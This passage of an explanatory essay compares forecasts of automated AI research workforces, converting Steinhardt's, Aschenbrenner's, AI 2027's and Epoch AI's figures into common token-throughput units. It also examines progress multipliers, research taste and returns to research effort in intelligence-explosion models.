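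Words per second is a doubtful measure of thinking by then. In the scenario, Agent-3 no longer has to write out its reasoning because it passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which could hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. Dean's speeds are forward passes per second, and one of Agent-3's passes might involve much more or much less thinking than a person does per word.

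### What counts as a superhuman coder

Agent-3 is the first AI in the scenario to reach the milestone of superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, another of the scenario's supplements, defined this as an AI system that meets three conditions:

- With 5 percent of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.
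- The agents can do such tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

Coding tasks include implementing an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running. A company with 500 research engineers would need at least 15,000 agents. If each agent did 30 times as much work as the best engineer, together they would match the output of 450,000 such engineers.

This definition measures speed by the time a task takes. An agent that writes 30 times as fast as a person could fall short if it needed many more words, had to correct mistakes, or spent most of its time waiting for programs to run. Writing only ten times as fast could be enough if the agent solved the task more directly. Dean's calculation of tokens per second can't show whether a model meets this condition.

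This is partly why the scenario treats 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as only 50,000 of the best human coders, sped up 30 times. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that each superhuman coder uses a scaffold, a program that coordinates several copies working on parts of a task, with an average of roughly eight copies per coder. But 200,000 copies divided by eight gives 25,000 coders, so the published 50,000 would need four copies each. The difference hardly affects the story, because 25,000 coders would still be 30 times a staff of about 830 engineers.

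The ratio would also change from task to task, because Agent-3 controls how much computing it spends on each one. It can think for longer, explore several plans, make many attempts and keep the best, or start more copies to get past a bottleneck. OpenBrain can assign many copies to an urgent task and one to a routine task.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic also estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that codes at human cost and speed to one that meets the requirements for numbers and speed. They based their estimates on how quickly the price of a given AI ability had been falling. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 13.5. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from one month to four years, so a workforce on this scale might be years away even after AI could do all the coding.

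### A fourfold gain from 50,000 coders

AI 2027 measures the effect of the workforce with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, which the authors thought accounted for about half of AI progress.

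With Agent-3's coders, the multiplier is only 4, which Kokotajlo and Lifland called their "uncertain best guess". Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so overall AI progress is only about twice as fast.

The main reason is that research needs more than code. The 50,000 coders can implement an experiment almost as soon as someone thinks of it, but chips are scarce, and someone has to decide which experiments to run on them. AI 2027 calls this judgement research taste. It forecasts that AI will learn research taste later than coding, because it takes longer to find out whether a choice was good and there is less data to learn from. OpenBrain therefore keeps its human researchers to direct the copies. Each additional coder also helps less once the most useful code has been written.

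As in Aschenbrenner's example of partly automated research, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup. If coding took up three quarters of a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only four times as fast. AI 2027 derives its figure differently, and in practice researchers with unlimited code would change what they work on.

In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said their method combined rough calculations with surveys. In the surveys, they asked, among other things, how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. Lifland also said that in the group's later model, even infinite coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold.

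By Dean's figures, the AI copies would have much less experiment compute for each hour of thinking than OpenAI's employees had in 2024. He estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments that year, or ten per employee if it had 1,000 employees, as he assumes. In the third quarter of 2027, the company in his forecast has about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for experiments and 500,000 copies, or nearly seven H100-equivalents per copy. But each copy thinks about 27 times as fast as a person, so it has only a quarter of an H100-hour for each hour of thinking at human speed. Even if eight copies count as one worker, that worker has the equivalent of only two H100s, compared with ten for an OpenAI employee in 2024.

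### How the multiplier reaches 50

The multiplier doesn't stay at 4 for long:

| Date in the scenario | Most advanced model | Copies | Speed against a person | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | | | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | | | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30× | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | | | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50× | 50 |

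Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and each copy becomes about 1.7 times as fast, so together they do 2.5 times as much thinking. The multiplier grows more than twelvefold over the same period. Most of that increase must come from the copies' greater skill, and some from the larger share of compute for experiments.

In the scenario, once coding is automated, OpenBrain can quickly build training environments for the things Agent-3 does badly. In one kind, it gives a thousand copies a few hundred GPUs and some research problems, and scores them on how impressive their results are. By June, most of the human staff can't contribute usefully any more, but the best researchers' taste still matters, and research would slow by 50 percent without people. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is better at AI research than any human.

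Each copy of Agent-4 does almost a year's thinking every week, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. So in a year of their own time, 300,000 researchers, each better than any human, achieve only about as much as OpenBrain's human staff would have achieved in a year without AI. AI 2027 attributes this to the shortage of compute for experiments. It puts much less weight on the number of copies than Aschenbrenner did, and the fast progress it forecasts depends instead on the copies' speed and on how quickly AI can learn research taste.

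Little evidence supports that second assumption. In his interview, Lifland said nobody had published a study of how quickly research taste improves as models become more capable, although he considered that rate the most important quantity for a fast takeoff. All of the scenario's multipliers of 10 or more depend on it.

The multiplier also doesn't measure how much is left to discover. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that halves every year with human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if the cost could halve only five to ten more times, the AI researchers would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days.

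This matters most for the multiplier of 2,000 that Dean listed for the last quarter of 2027. Taken literally, that is 500 years of ordinary algorithmic research in three months. Dean expected algorithms to be near the limits of efficiency by then, so the company would probably run out of improvements long before making 500 years' worth.

### Revised dates and a weaker milestone

AI 2027 presented its scenario as one of many possible futures. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but their median estimates were later. They also thought the scenario's 2027 progress, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

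Even at publication, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. According to AXRP's interview, the scenario used 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. His median had moved later by the time they finished, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story. Dean's compute forecast was mostly ready early on, and the authors copied its figures into the scenario.

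They soon found errors in the model they had used to explain their dates. In May 2025, after receiving feedback, Lifland changed several of its assumptions. His median forecast for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one version of the model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

In December, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in how the progress multiplier grew before AI could do all the coding. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and eventually reaches 8.5. They meant the gain above 1 to grow at a steady rate, which would make the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead applied that growth to the whole multiplier and produced 3.06. The forecast therefore had AI speeding up its own development too much and too early, and correcting this moved the median by about nine months.

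Lifland described a more basic error in the interview. In the model, a multiplier of 2 made software improve twice as fast as before. But the multiplier compares AI with human researchers working on the same problems at the same time, when the easy discoveries have already been made. If humans alone would then progress at half their old rate, a multiplier of 2 only restores that rate.

At the end of 2025 the group published a new model, the AI Futures Model, which corrected this. It also includes growth in the company's computing power, which the old takeoff forecast left out, and puts much less weight on AI speeding up research before coding is fully automated.

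The new model replaces the superhuman coder with a weaker milestone, the automated coder. This AI must be able to replace all of a company's human coders, but it doesn't have to provide 30 times as many or work 30 times as fast. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A company could reach it with a much smaller or slower AI workforce than OpenBrain's, so dates for the two milestones aren't directly comparable.

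Research taste has a larger role in the new model. Lifland treats it as a multiplier on experiments, so that a researcher with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same chips. Whether better taste alone could produce an accelerating takeoff depends on two quantities, both measured in factors of ten:

- M is how much research effort grows when software becomes ten times more efficient.
- β is how much the accumulated total of research effort has to grow to make software ten times more efficient.

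Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. For example, suppose M is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Making software ten times more efficient would raise research effort about 3.2-fold, but the next tenfold improvement would require only 2.5 times as much accumulated research effort. Each tenfold improvement would therefore take less time than the last. In this simplified version, the number of copies doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

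Lifland estimated M partly from surveys about how much researchers differ in taste, and partly from how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability in other fields. He estimated β from the history of AI progress since the early 2010s. He acknowledged large uncertainty. His median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months.

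Lifland gave the interview several months before AXRP published it in August 2026. He said Kokotajlo's medians were 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for AGI. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been two years earlier when the scenario came out. Lifland's own medians were 2032 and 2035, but he said recent progress, including the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, might lead him to move them earlier.

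In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, gentic.news reported. They said that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, and that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was still growing rapidly.

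## The forecasts converted to common units

Steinhardt forecast the equivalent of 1.5 million people, Aschenbrenner forecast 100 million, and AI 2027 forecasts 200,000 copies when AI takes over coding. The largest number is 500 times the smallest. But Steinhardt counts people who think at 500 tokens a minute, Aschenbrenner counts people who think at 100, and AI 2027 counts running copies. In tokens per second, the three forecasts are within a factor of about 20 and rank in a different order.

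### The conversion

The conversion takes two steps:

- throughput = number of copies × tokens per second from each copy
- human-equivalents = throughput × 60 ÷ 500

The figure of 500 tokens a minute is Steinhardt's estimate of how fast a human thinks. It is convenient because it lies between the rates in the other two forecasts, but it isn't necessarily right. Where a forecaster published only a number of people, multiplying that number by the thinking rate the forecaster assumed gives the total token rate.

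Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers convert like this:

- 100 million people × 100 tokens a minute = 10 billion tokens a minute
- 10 billion ÷ 60 = 167 million tokens a second
- 167 million × 60 ÷ 500 = 20 million human-equivalents

This result includes the rounding in *Situational Awareness*. Without the rounding, the researchers' half of the fleet would produce 139 million tokens a second, equivalent to about 17 million people.

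| Forecast | Year | Hardware counted | Human thinking rate used (tokens a minute) | Throughput (tokens a second) | Human-equivalents at 500 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2030 | Whole training cluster | 500 | 12.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | Half of a fleet for running models | 100 | 167 million | 20 million |
| AI 2027, first quarter | 2027 | 6% of one company's compute | 800 | 69 million | 8.3 million |
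| AI 2027, fourth quarter | 2027 | 6% of one company's compute | 800 | 258 million | 31 million |
| Amodei, for each million copies | About 2027 | Training hardware | None given | 83–833 million | 10–100 million |
| For comparison: OpenAI's estimated output | 2025 | Chips that run its models | 500 | 220 million | 26 million |

The AI 2027 rows use Dean's quarterly averages. His higher summary figure for the end of the year, about 670 million tokens a second, would convert to 80 million people.

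Amodei's row is a range because he gave no token rate and no exact number of copies. The range assumes that 10 to 100 times human speed means 10 to 100 times 500 tokens a minute. But the model in his example writes a page at about 33 tokens a second. A million copies at that speed would be equivalent to 4 million people, well below the bottom of the range.

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 19 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025.

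### Why the figures differ

The forecasts assume different human thinking rates, which accounts for much of the difference between their published headcounts. A cluster that produces 100 million tokens a second counts as 60 million people at Aschenbrenner's rate, 12 million at Steinhardt's and 7.5 million at AI 2027's. Using Steinhardt's rate for every forecast cuts Aschenbrenner's workforce to a fifth and makes AI 2027's 1.6 times as large. Aschenbrenner's published headcount is 67 times Steinhardt's, but his throughput is about 13 times as high.

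Most of that remaining gap comes from hardware. Steinhardt's training run of 10²⁸ FLOP over 1.2 years would take roughly 700,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, if the chips achieve 30 to 40 percent of their theoretical maximum. Aschenbrenner set aside about 15 million A100-equivalents for his researchers. An H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100, so that is nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. Dean's 6 percent share starts as the smallest, at 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, and reaches a million in the fourth.

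AI 2027 gets its high throughput from each chip's output:

- Steinhardt's cluster produces 14 to 19 tokens a second per H100-equivalent.
- Aschenbrenner's fleet produces about 30.
- Dean's chips produce about 170 in the first quarter and 260 in the fourth.

The first-quarter figure is surprisingly high, because Dean's model has 10 trillion parameters, about as many as the model Steinhardt's budget would train. Part of the gain comes from Dean's 4-bit arithmetic, and most of the rest comes from ignoring the limit on how much arithmetic the chips can do. If the chips ran at 30 to 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, as he assumed elsewhere, throughput would fall to between 24 and 32 million tokens a second, equivalent to about 3 to 4 million people. The fourth-quarter figure doesn't need this correction, because by then the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters and needs only about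 a quarter of the maximum.

Aschenbrenner's throughput estimate also depends on the price of a token. He used GPT-4 Turbo's price of 3 cents per thousand tokens, while Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, uses 1 cent. If the price reflects chip time, his fleet could produce three times as many tokens at the lower price, and his 20 million human-equivalents would become 60 million.

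Prices for a fixed level of performance have dropped much faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's assumption of steady prices, which was about the best model available at any time. Developers can spend the savings on a more capable model, which keeps the price of its tokens up. If the 13-fold trend continued after the first automated researcher was built, the same money would buy about 13 times as much of that researcher's work a year later. The trend can't go straight into the throughput column, however, because a task can also become cheaper when a model needs fewer tokens for it or the seller accepts a smaller profit.

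### How many tokens is a thought?

Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute comes from a psychology study, Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990). Korba had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded electrical activity in the muscles they use for speech. For each problem, the participants then reported the clipped inner speech they had used and expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved it. Steinhardt took 380 words a minute from the clipped version and about 4,200 from the full one. Korba's abstract, reprinted in Curionic's *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*, describes the full version as equivalent to speech at over 4,000 words a minute.

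Both counts rely on people's reports of what they had just been thinking. The muscle recordings give the clipped count some independent support, but the match was closer when people were solving simple problems quickly, which is very different from doing research.

People also probably don't think 4,200 words a minute in the ordinary sense. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) found that people produced full sentences faster silently than aloud, and attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the mouth and tongue. But 4,200 words a minute is 26 times the rate of normal speech, and skipping those movements could hardly account for so large a difference. Korba's higher figure is better read as the length of the explanation a person could give for a few seconds of thought.

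For a language model, that may be the fairer comparison, since models usually do write the explanation out. At four tokens to three words, 4,200 words a minute is 5,600 tokens. The human-equivalents then shrink about elevenfold:

- Steinhardt: from 1.5 million to about 134,000
- Aschenbrenner: from 20 million to 1.8 million
- AI 2027, first quarter: from 8.3 million to 740,000
- AI 2027, fourth quarter: from 31 million to 2.8 million

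At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100, all the headcounts would be five times as large as at 500 tokens a minute, so Steinhardt's forecast would be for 7.5 million people. The choice of rate can change any of these headcounts by a factor of 56, but the ratios between them stay the same.

In Amodei's row, by contrast, the number of human equivalents doesn't depend on the assumed human thinking rate. He gave speed as a multiple of a person's, so a million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed are worth 10 to 100 million people. A faster human rate instead raises the number of tokens the hardware has to produce. If people think at 5,600 tokens a minute, each copy would have to write between 930 and 9,300 tokens a second, and even the lower figure is about 28 times the speed in his example.

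### Counting by the task

A thinking rate also doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs for a given piece of work. Current models often write long hidden reasoning before they answer, even for steps a person makes at once. Dean assumed a ratio of eight to one for this reasoning in OpenAI's 2024 models, but his copy counts for 2027 include no such adjustment.

Epoch AI therefore tried a second method, using the software tasks that METR gives to both people and models. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would use 30,000 in that hour, so the model needed roughly 3 to 33 times as many. If the future models also needed that many, Steinhardt's workforce would be between 45,000 and 450,000 people, and Aschenbrenner's between 600,000 and 6 million. AI 2027's would start the year between 250,000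 and 2.5 million.

The same data can be used to check Aschenbrenner's count without assuming a thinking rate. At his price and his 6,000 tokens an hour, an hour of human thought costs 18 cents. At GPT-5's price, a software task that takes a person an hour costs $1 to $10. He assumed that each chip costs $1 an hour, so at GPT-5's cost per task, 15 million chips would do the work of 1.5 to 15 million people. That is far below 100 million, even though the price per token had fallen. GPT-5's price may include a profit, which would make this estimate too low.

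Software tasks may not be typical, either. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a person's thinking time. The same chips running the same model would therefore yield a higher headcount if the estimate were based on translation rather than debugging.

Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by a person's thinking in tokens over an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers. (The table's figure is 26 million because it is based on 24 hours of thinking a day.) Counting by task gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million.

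Epoch AI also tried an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain (about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). This gave only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls that roughly 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same figure for the brain's computing power, and dividing each forecast's hardware by it changes the order of the forecasts. If chips run at 30 to 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, AI 2027's first-quarter workforce is equivalent to 120,000 to 160,000 brains, Steinhardt's cluster to about 260,000, and Aschenbrenner's half-fleet to 1.4 to 1.9 million. AI 2027 drops below Steinhardt because this method ignores how many tokens each chip produces. The method also depends on the brain's computing power, which nobody has been able to estimate precisely.

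### Volume without skill

Throughput is the most reliable of these measures because it needs no assumption about people. It is good enough to show that Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers would write less in total than AI 2027's 600,000 copies at the end of the same year.

OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 was already higher than Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 and about 18 times Steinhardt's for 2030, although OpenAI plainly didn't have 26 million AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token. The models Steinhardt and Dean had in mind would use around 20 trillion, at least 30 times as much. More computation per token doesn't guarantee a better token, and a later model may produce better text with less computation, but the volume of text is clearly a very poor measure of the skill of the model that writes it.

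Much of the text may also be redundant. When eight copies attempt the same problem and a program keeps the best answer, throughput includes all eight attempts. Dean guessed that OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for every one it kept as high-quality training data. *AI 2027* equates 200,000 copies running at 30 times human speed with 50,000 of the best human coders working at that speed, or four copies per coder.

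The forecasts also differ in how long a copy can work before it needs help. Steinhardt expected several days of human-equivalent work, while Amodei's definition requires tasks that last weeks. A copy that goes wrong on the second day of a month-long project can keep producing tokens at full speed until somebody notices. Epoch AI limited its estimate to tasks that AI could already do, because the models of 2025 could not finish many others however much computing they used.

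## 2024 to 2026: from number of workers to rate of progress

A count of copies or tokens doesn't show how much faster research would go. Aschenbrenner expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, while AI 2027 estimated that its first 50,000 superhuman coders would speed it up only fourfold. Both figures were based mostly on judgement. Other estimates of the speedup have used interviews, economic models and thought experiments. Much of the disagreement is about what research needs besides researchers.

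### Thirty copies of every colleague

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra hardware so that they didn't take chips from experiments.

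Both figures of 30 also appear in AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Dean gave feedback on the interview report, but it is unclear who chose the numbers first.

The interviewers asked each researcher to pick a real project that had taken at least a month and estimate how long it would have taken with the copies. They then asked how quickly the company would make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

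| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Overall progress | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 30 years' worth in 10 | 1.5×, rising to 3× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 10×, falling to about 3× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 3×, rising to 5–10× |

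Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, although Researcher 1's short-term estimate is below that range. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink over time. One thought progress would slow once the copies had made the easiest improvements, unless compute grew to match. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer within 3 to 10 years, and thought the copies would reach it much sooner.

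Every estimate is far below 900, mainly because experiments take time to run. One researcher said that experiments were already queued for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. Fields such as robotics also need data from the physical world, which arrives slowly however fast the copies think. The copies might also create work for each other, such as code to review.

The researchers disagreed much more about how far the copies could get around the shortage of compute. They estimated that eliminating all bugs would speed up experimental work by anywhere from 5 percent to a factor of five, and that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed it up by anywhere from 5 percent to a factor of ten. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of people and chips could speed up a whole project by a factor of 10 to 100, while Researcher 5 expected a 5 percent speedup.

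People who expected small gains thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. They pointed out that teams catch most bugs in small runs before starting a large one. Those who expected large gains thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that copies that had read all the research literature might pick more of those experiments.

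Small experiments can also miss discoveries. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a company that ran thousands of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might have rejected one of the most useful techniques in the field.

The sample is very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Even so, they expected other limits to cancel most of the benefit of a 900-fold increase in labour. Aschenbrenner's ratio, a tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase in labour, implies a smaller effect than most of their answers. If each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, a 900-fold increase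 speeds it up about threefold.

### When progress adds to the workforce

The interviewers kept the workforce at a fixed size, but in practice Aschenbrenner's feedback loop would enlarge it, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. Later in March 2025, Forethought published a model of this loop to examine whether software could improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware, which it calls a software intelligence explosion.

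Its simplest example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

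If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months, and so on. These times add up to eight months in total, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Real software would reach some limit first, but the example shows that progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns.

Forethought describes the strength of these returns with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. New capabilities count too: an improvement doubles software if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling the number of copies would. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in the same time. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

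| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, starting at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days each |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. A slowdown could still follow a year of large gains, since in the first row software improves about 30-fold in 300 days. Lifland's later condition for acceleration, M > β, generalizes this rule. If software that is ten times more efficient always provides ten times as much research effort, M is 1 and β is 1/r, so the condition becomes r > 1.

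Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly algorithms improved in the past with how quickly the amount of research grew. Forethought cites Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image-recognition figure is based on the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one.

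These estimates leave out new capabilities and some improvements made after training. Forethought believed each might double r, so its best guess was between 1 and 4. But some of the historical progress may have depended on the rapid growth in compute at the time, so Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Because that range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends heavily on judgement.

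Estimates of r published since then are mostly above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They caution that this result relies on limited data and simplified models.

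The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and Forethought guessed that it would double roughly every month or two soon after AI could do all of AI research. A workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers would therefore speed up progress three- to sixfold. Any much larger speed-up would have to come from the feedback loop.

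The months it takes to train each new model could also slow the loop, as Aschenbrenner had recognised. Both he and Forethought thought developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, so Forethought expected training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. For example, if algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut its training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

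### The penalty for parallel work

Forethought's example assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one. Economists usually assume a smaller gain, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. They often model this with an exponent below 1, so that if the number of researchers grows N-fold, progress speeds up by a factor of N raised to that exponent.

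There is no agreement on the right exponent. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 blog post by Greenblatt and Lifland about automated AI companies, uses 0.7 for a small increase in staff and 0.3 for a much larger one. In the discussion of the post, one participant gave 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

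With an exponent of 0.4, a million times more researchers would speed up progress by (10⁶)^0.4 = 10^2.4, or about 250 times. Other exponents give very different results:

| Exponent | Speed-up from 50 times more researchers | Speed-up from a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15× | 16,000× |
| 0.4 | 5× | 250× |
| 0.3 | 3× | 63× |
| 0.17 | 2× | 10× |

The last row shows the exponent implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast of a tenfold speed-up. Any of the usual penalties for parallel work would still leave a much larger speed-up, so shortages of compute, or discoveries that get harder to make, would have to account for the difference.

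Research also uses equipment and materials, which need their own exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 within total research effort, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending in American data. A second exponent applies to the total. If it is 0.4, the exponent on labour alone is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and a million times as many researchers would make progress only about 50 times faster.

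Penalties like these make the headcounts matter less. Measured in the same units, Aschenbrenner's workforce is about 13 times as large as Steinhardt's, but at an exponent of 0.4 it would make progress only 2.8 times as fast. The assumed human thinking rate can change a headcount by a factor of 56, but at the same exponent it changes the speed of progress by a factor of five.

The penalty applies to the number of workers, not their speed. Suppose a company gets its million times more labour from 10,000 times as many researchers, each working 100 times as fast. At an exponent of 0.4, the extra researchers speed up progress about 40 times, and their speed multiplies that by 100, so progress is about 4,000 times as fast. With a million times as many researchers working at the original speed, it would be about 250 times as fast.

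A developer would therefore have good reason to run fewer, faster copies, even at some loss of throughput. Under Steinhardt's rule, this trade speeds up research whenever the exponent is below two thirds. With an exponent of 0.4, copies running 25 times as fast would speed up progress about 3.6 times, even though the hardware would produce only a fifth as many tokens. With the much larger loss of throughput that SemiAnalysis measured, the rate of progress would stay roughly the same. But the extra speed helps only while copies are thinking, not while they wait for experiments.

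### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of the post on slow corporations, and Lifland assisted. Greenblatt and Lifland approach the problem from the other direction by asking how much a company would suffer if its researchers became slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
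| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI copies thinking 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt took these figures more or less from AI 2027, though his own estimates were similar.

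He guessed that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argued that if slower, fewer and less skilled researchers slow a company's progress by at least a factor of ten, then faster, more numerous and more skilled ones should speed it up by at least as much. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain very little should expect SlowCorp to do almost as well as NormalCorp, which is hard to believe. His best guess was that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

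The staff numbers aren't symmetrical because Greenblatt allowed for the penalty on parallel work. Going from 800 researchers to 4,000 at an exponent of 0.7 multiplies effective labour by a little over three, as does going from 4,000 to 200,000 at 0.3. With the 50-fold gain in speed, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp, before counting its greater skill. Anyone who estimates a speed-up of 20 is therefore already assuming that other limits take away most of the benefit.

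Greenblatt considered several reasons why adding labour might speed up progress less than losing it would slow it down. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow very little wheat, but a hundred times more water would hardly improve the harvest. AI companies may have a similar balance between staff and chips. He doubted that this matters much, because research compute had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and the field had kept progressing throughout. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times faster, so he saw no reason why extra speed should stop helping at exactly the human level.

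He also imagined aliens who are 50 times slower than people. NormalCorp would look to them like an automated company, and they could make the same argument, wrongly, that its speed would be wasted. He argued that unless researchers know of something special about human speed, they should take seriously the possibility that they are making the same mistake as the aliens.

A commenter found a weakness in the comparison. Nobody's methods suit SlowCorp's ratio of 625,000 H100s per researcher. A company that had always worked this way would have automated much of its testing and learned to complete large training runs in a day, so much of SlowCorp's difficulty may come from the sudden change in its resources. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt, so its speed-up could still be large. But if SlowCorp would be less than ten times slower once it had adapted, the comparison no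 longer implies that AutomatedCorp would be at least ten times faster.

### Experiments at the frontier

Other participants in the discussion thought Greenblatt had misunderstood the compute objection. In their view, research needs experiments nearly as large as the latest models. Total compute and the size of the latest models have both grown enormously since AlexNet, so the number of such experiments may not have grown much. If researchers had never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, more chips would probably have stopped helping long ago.

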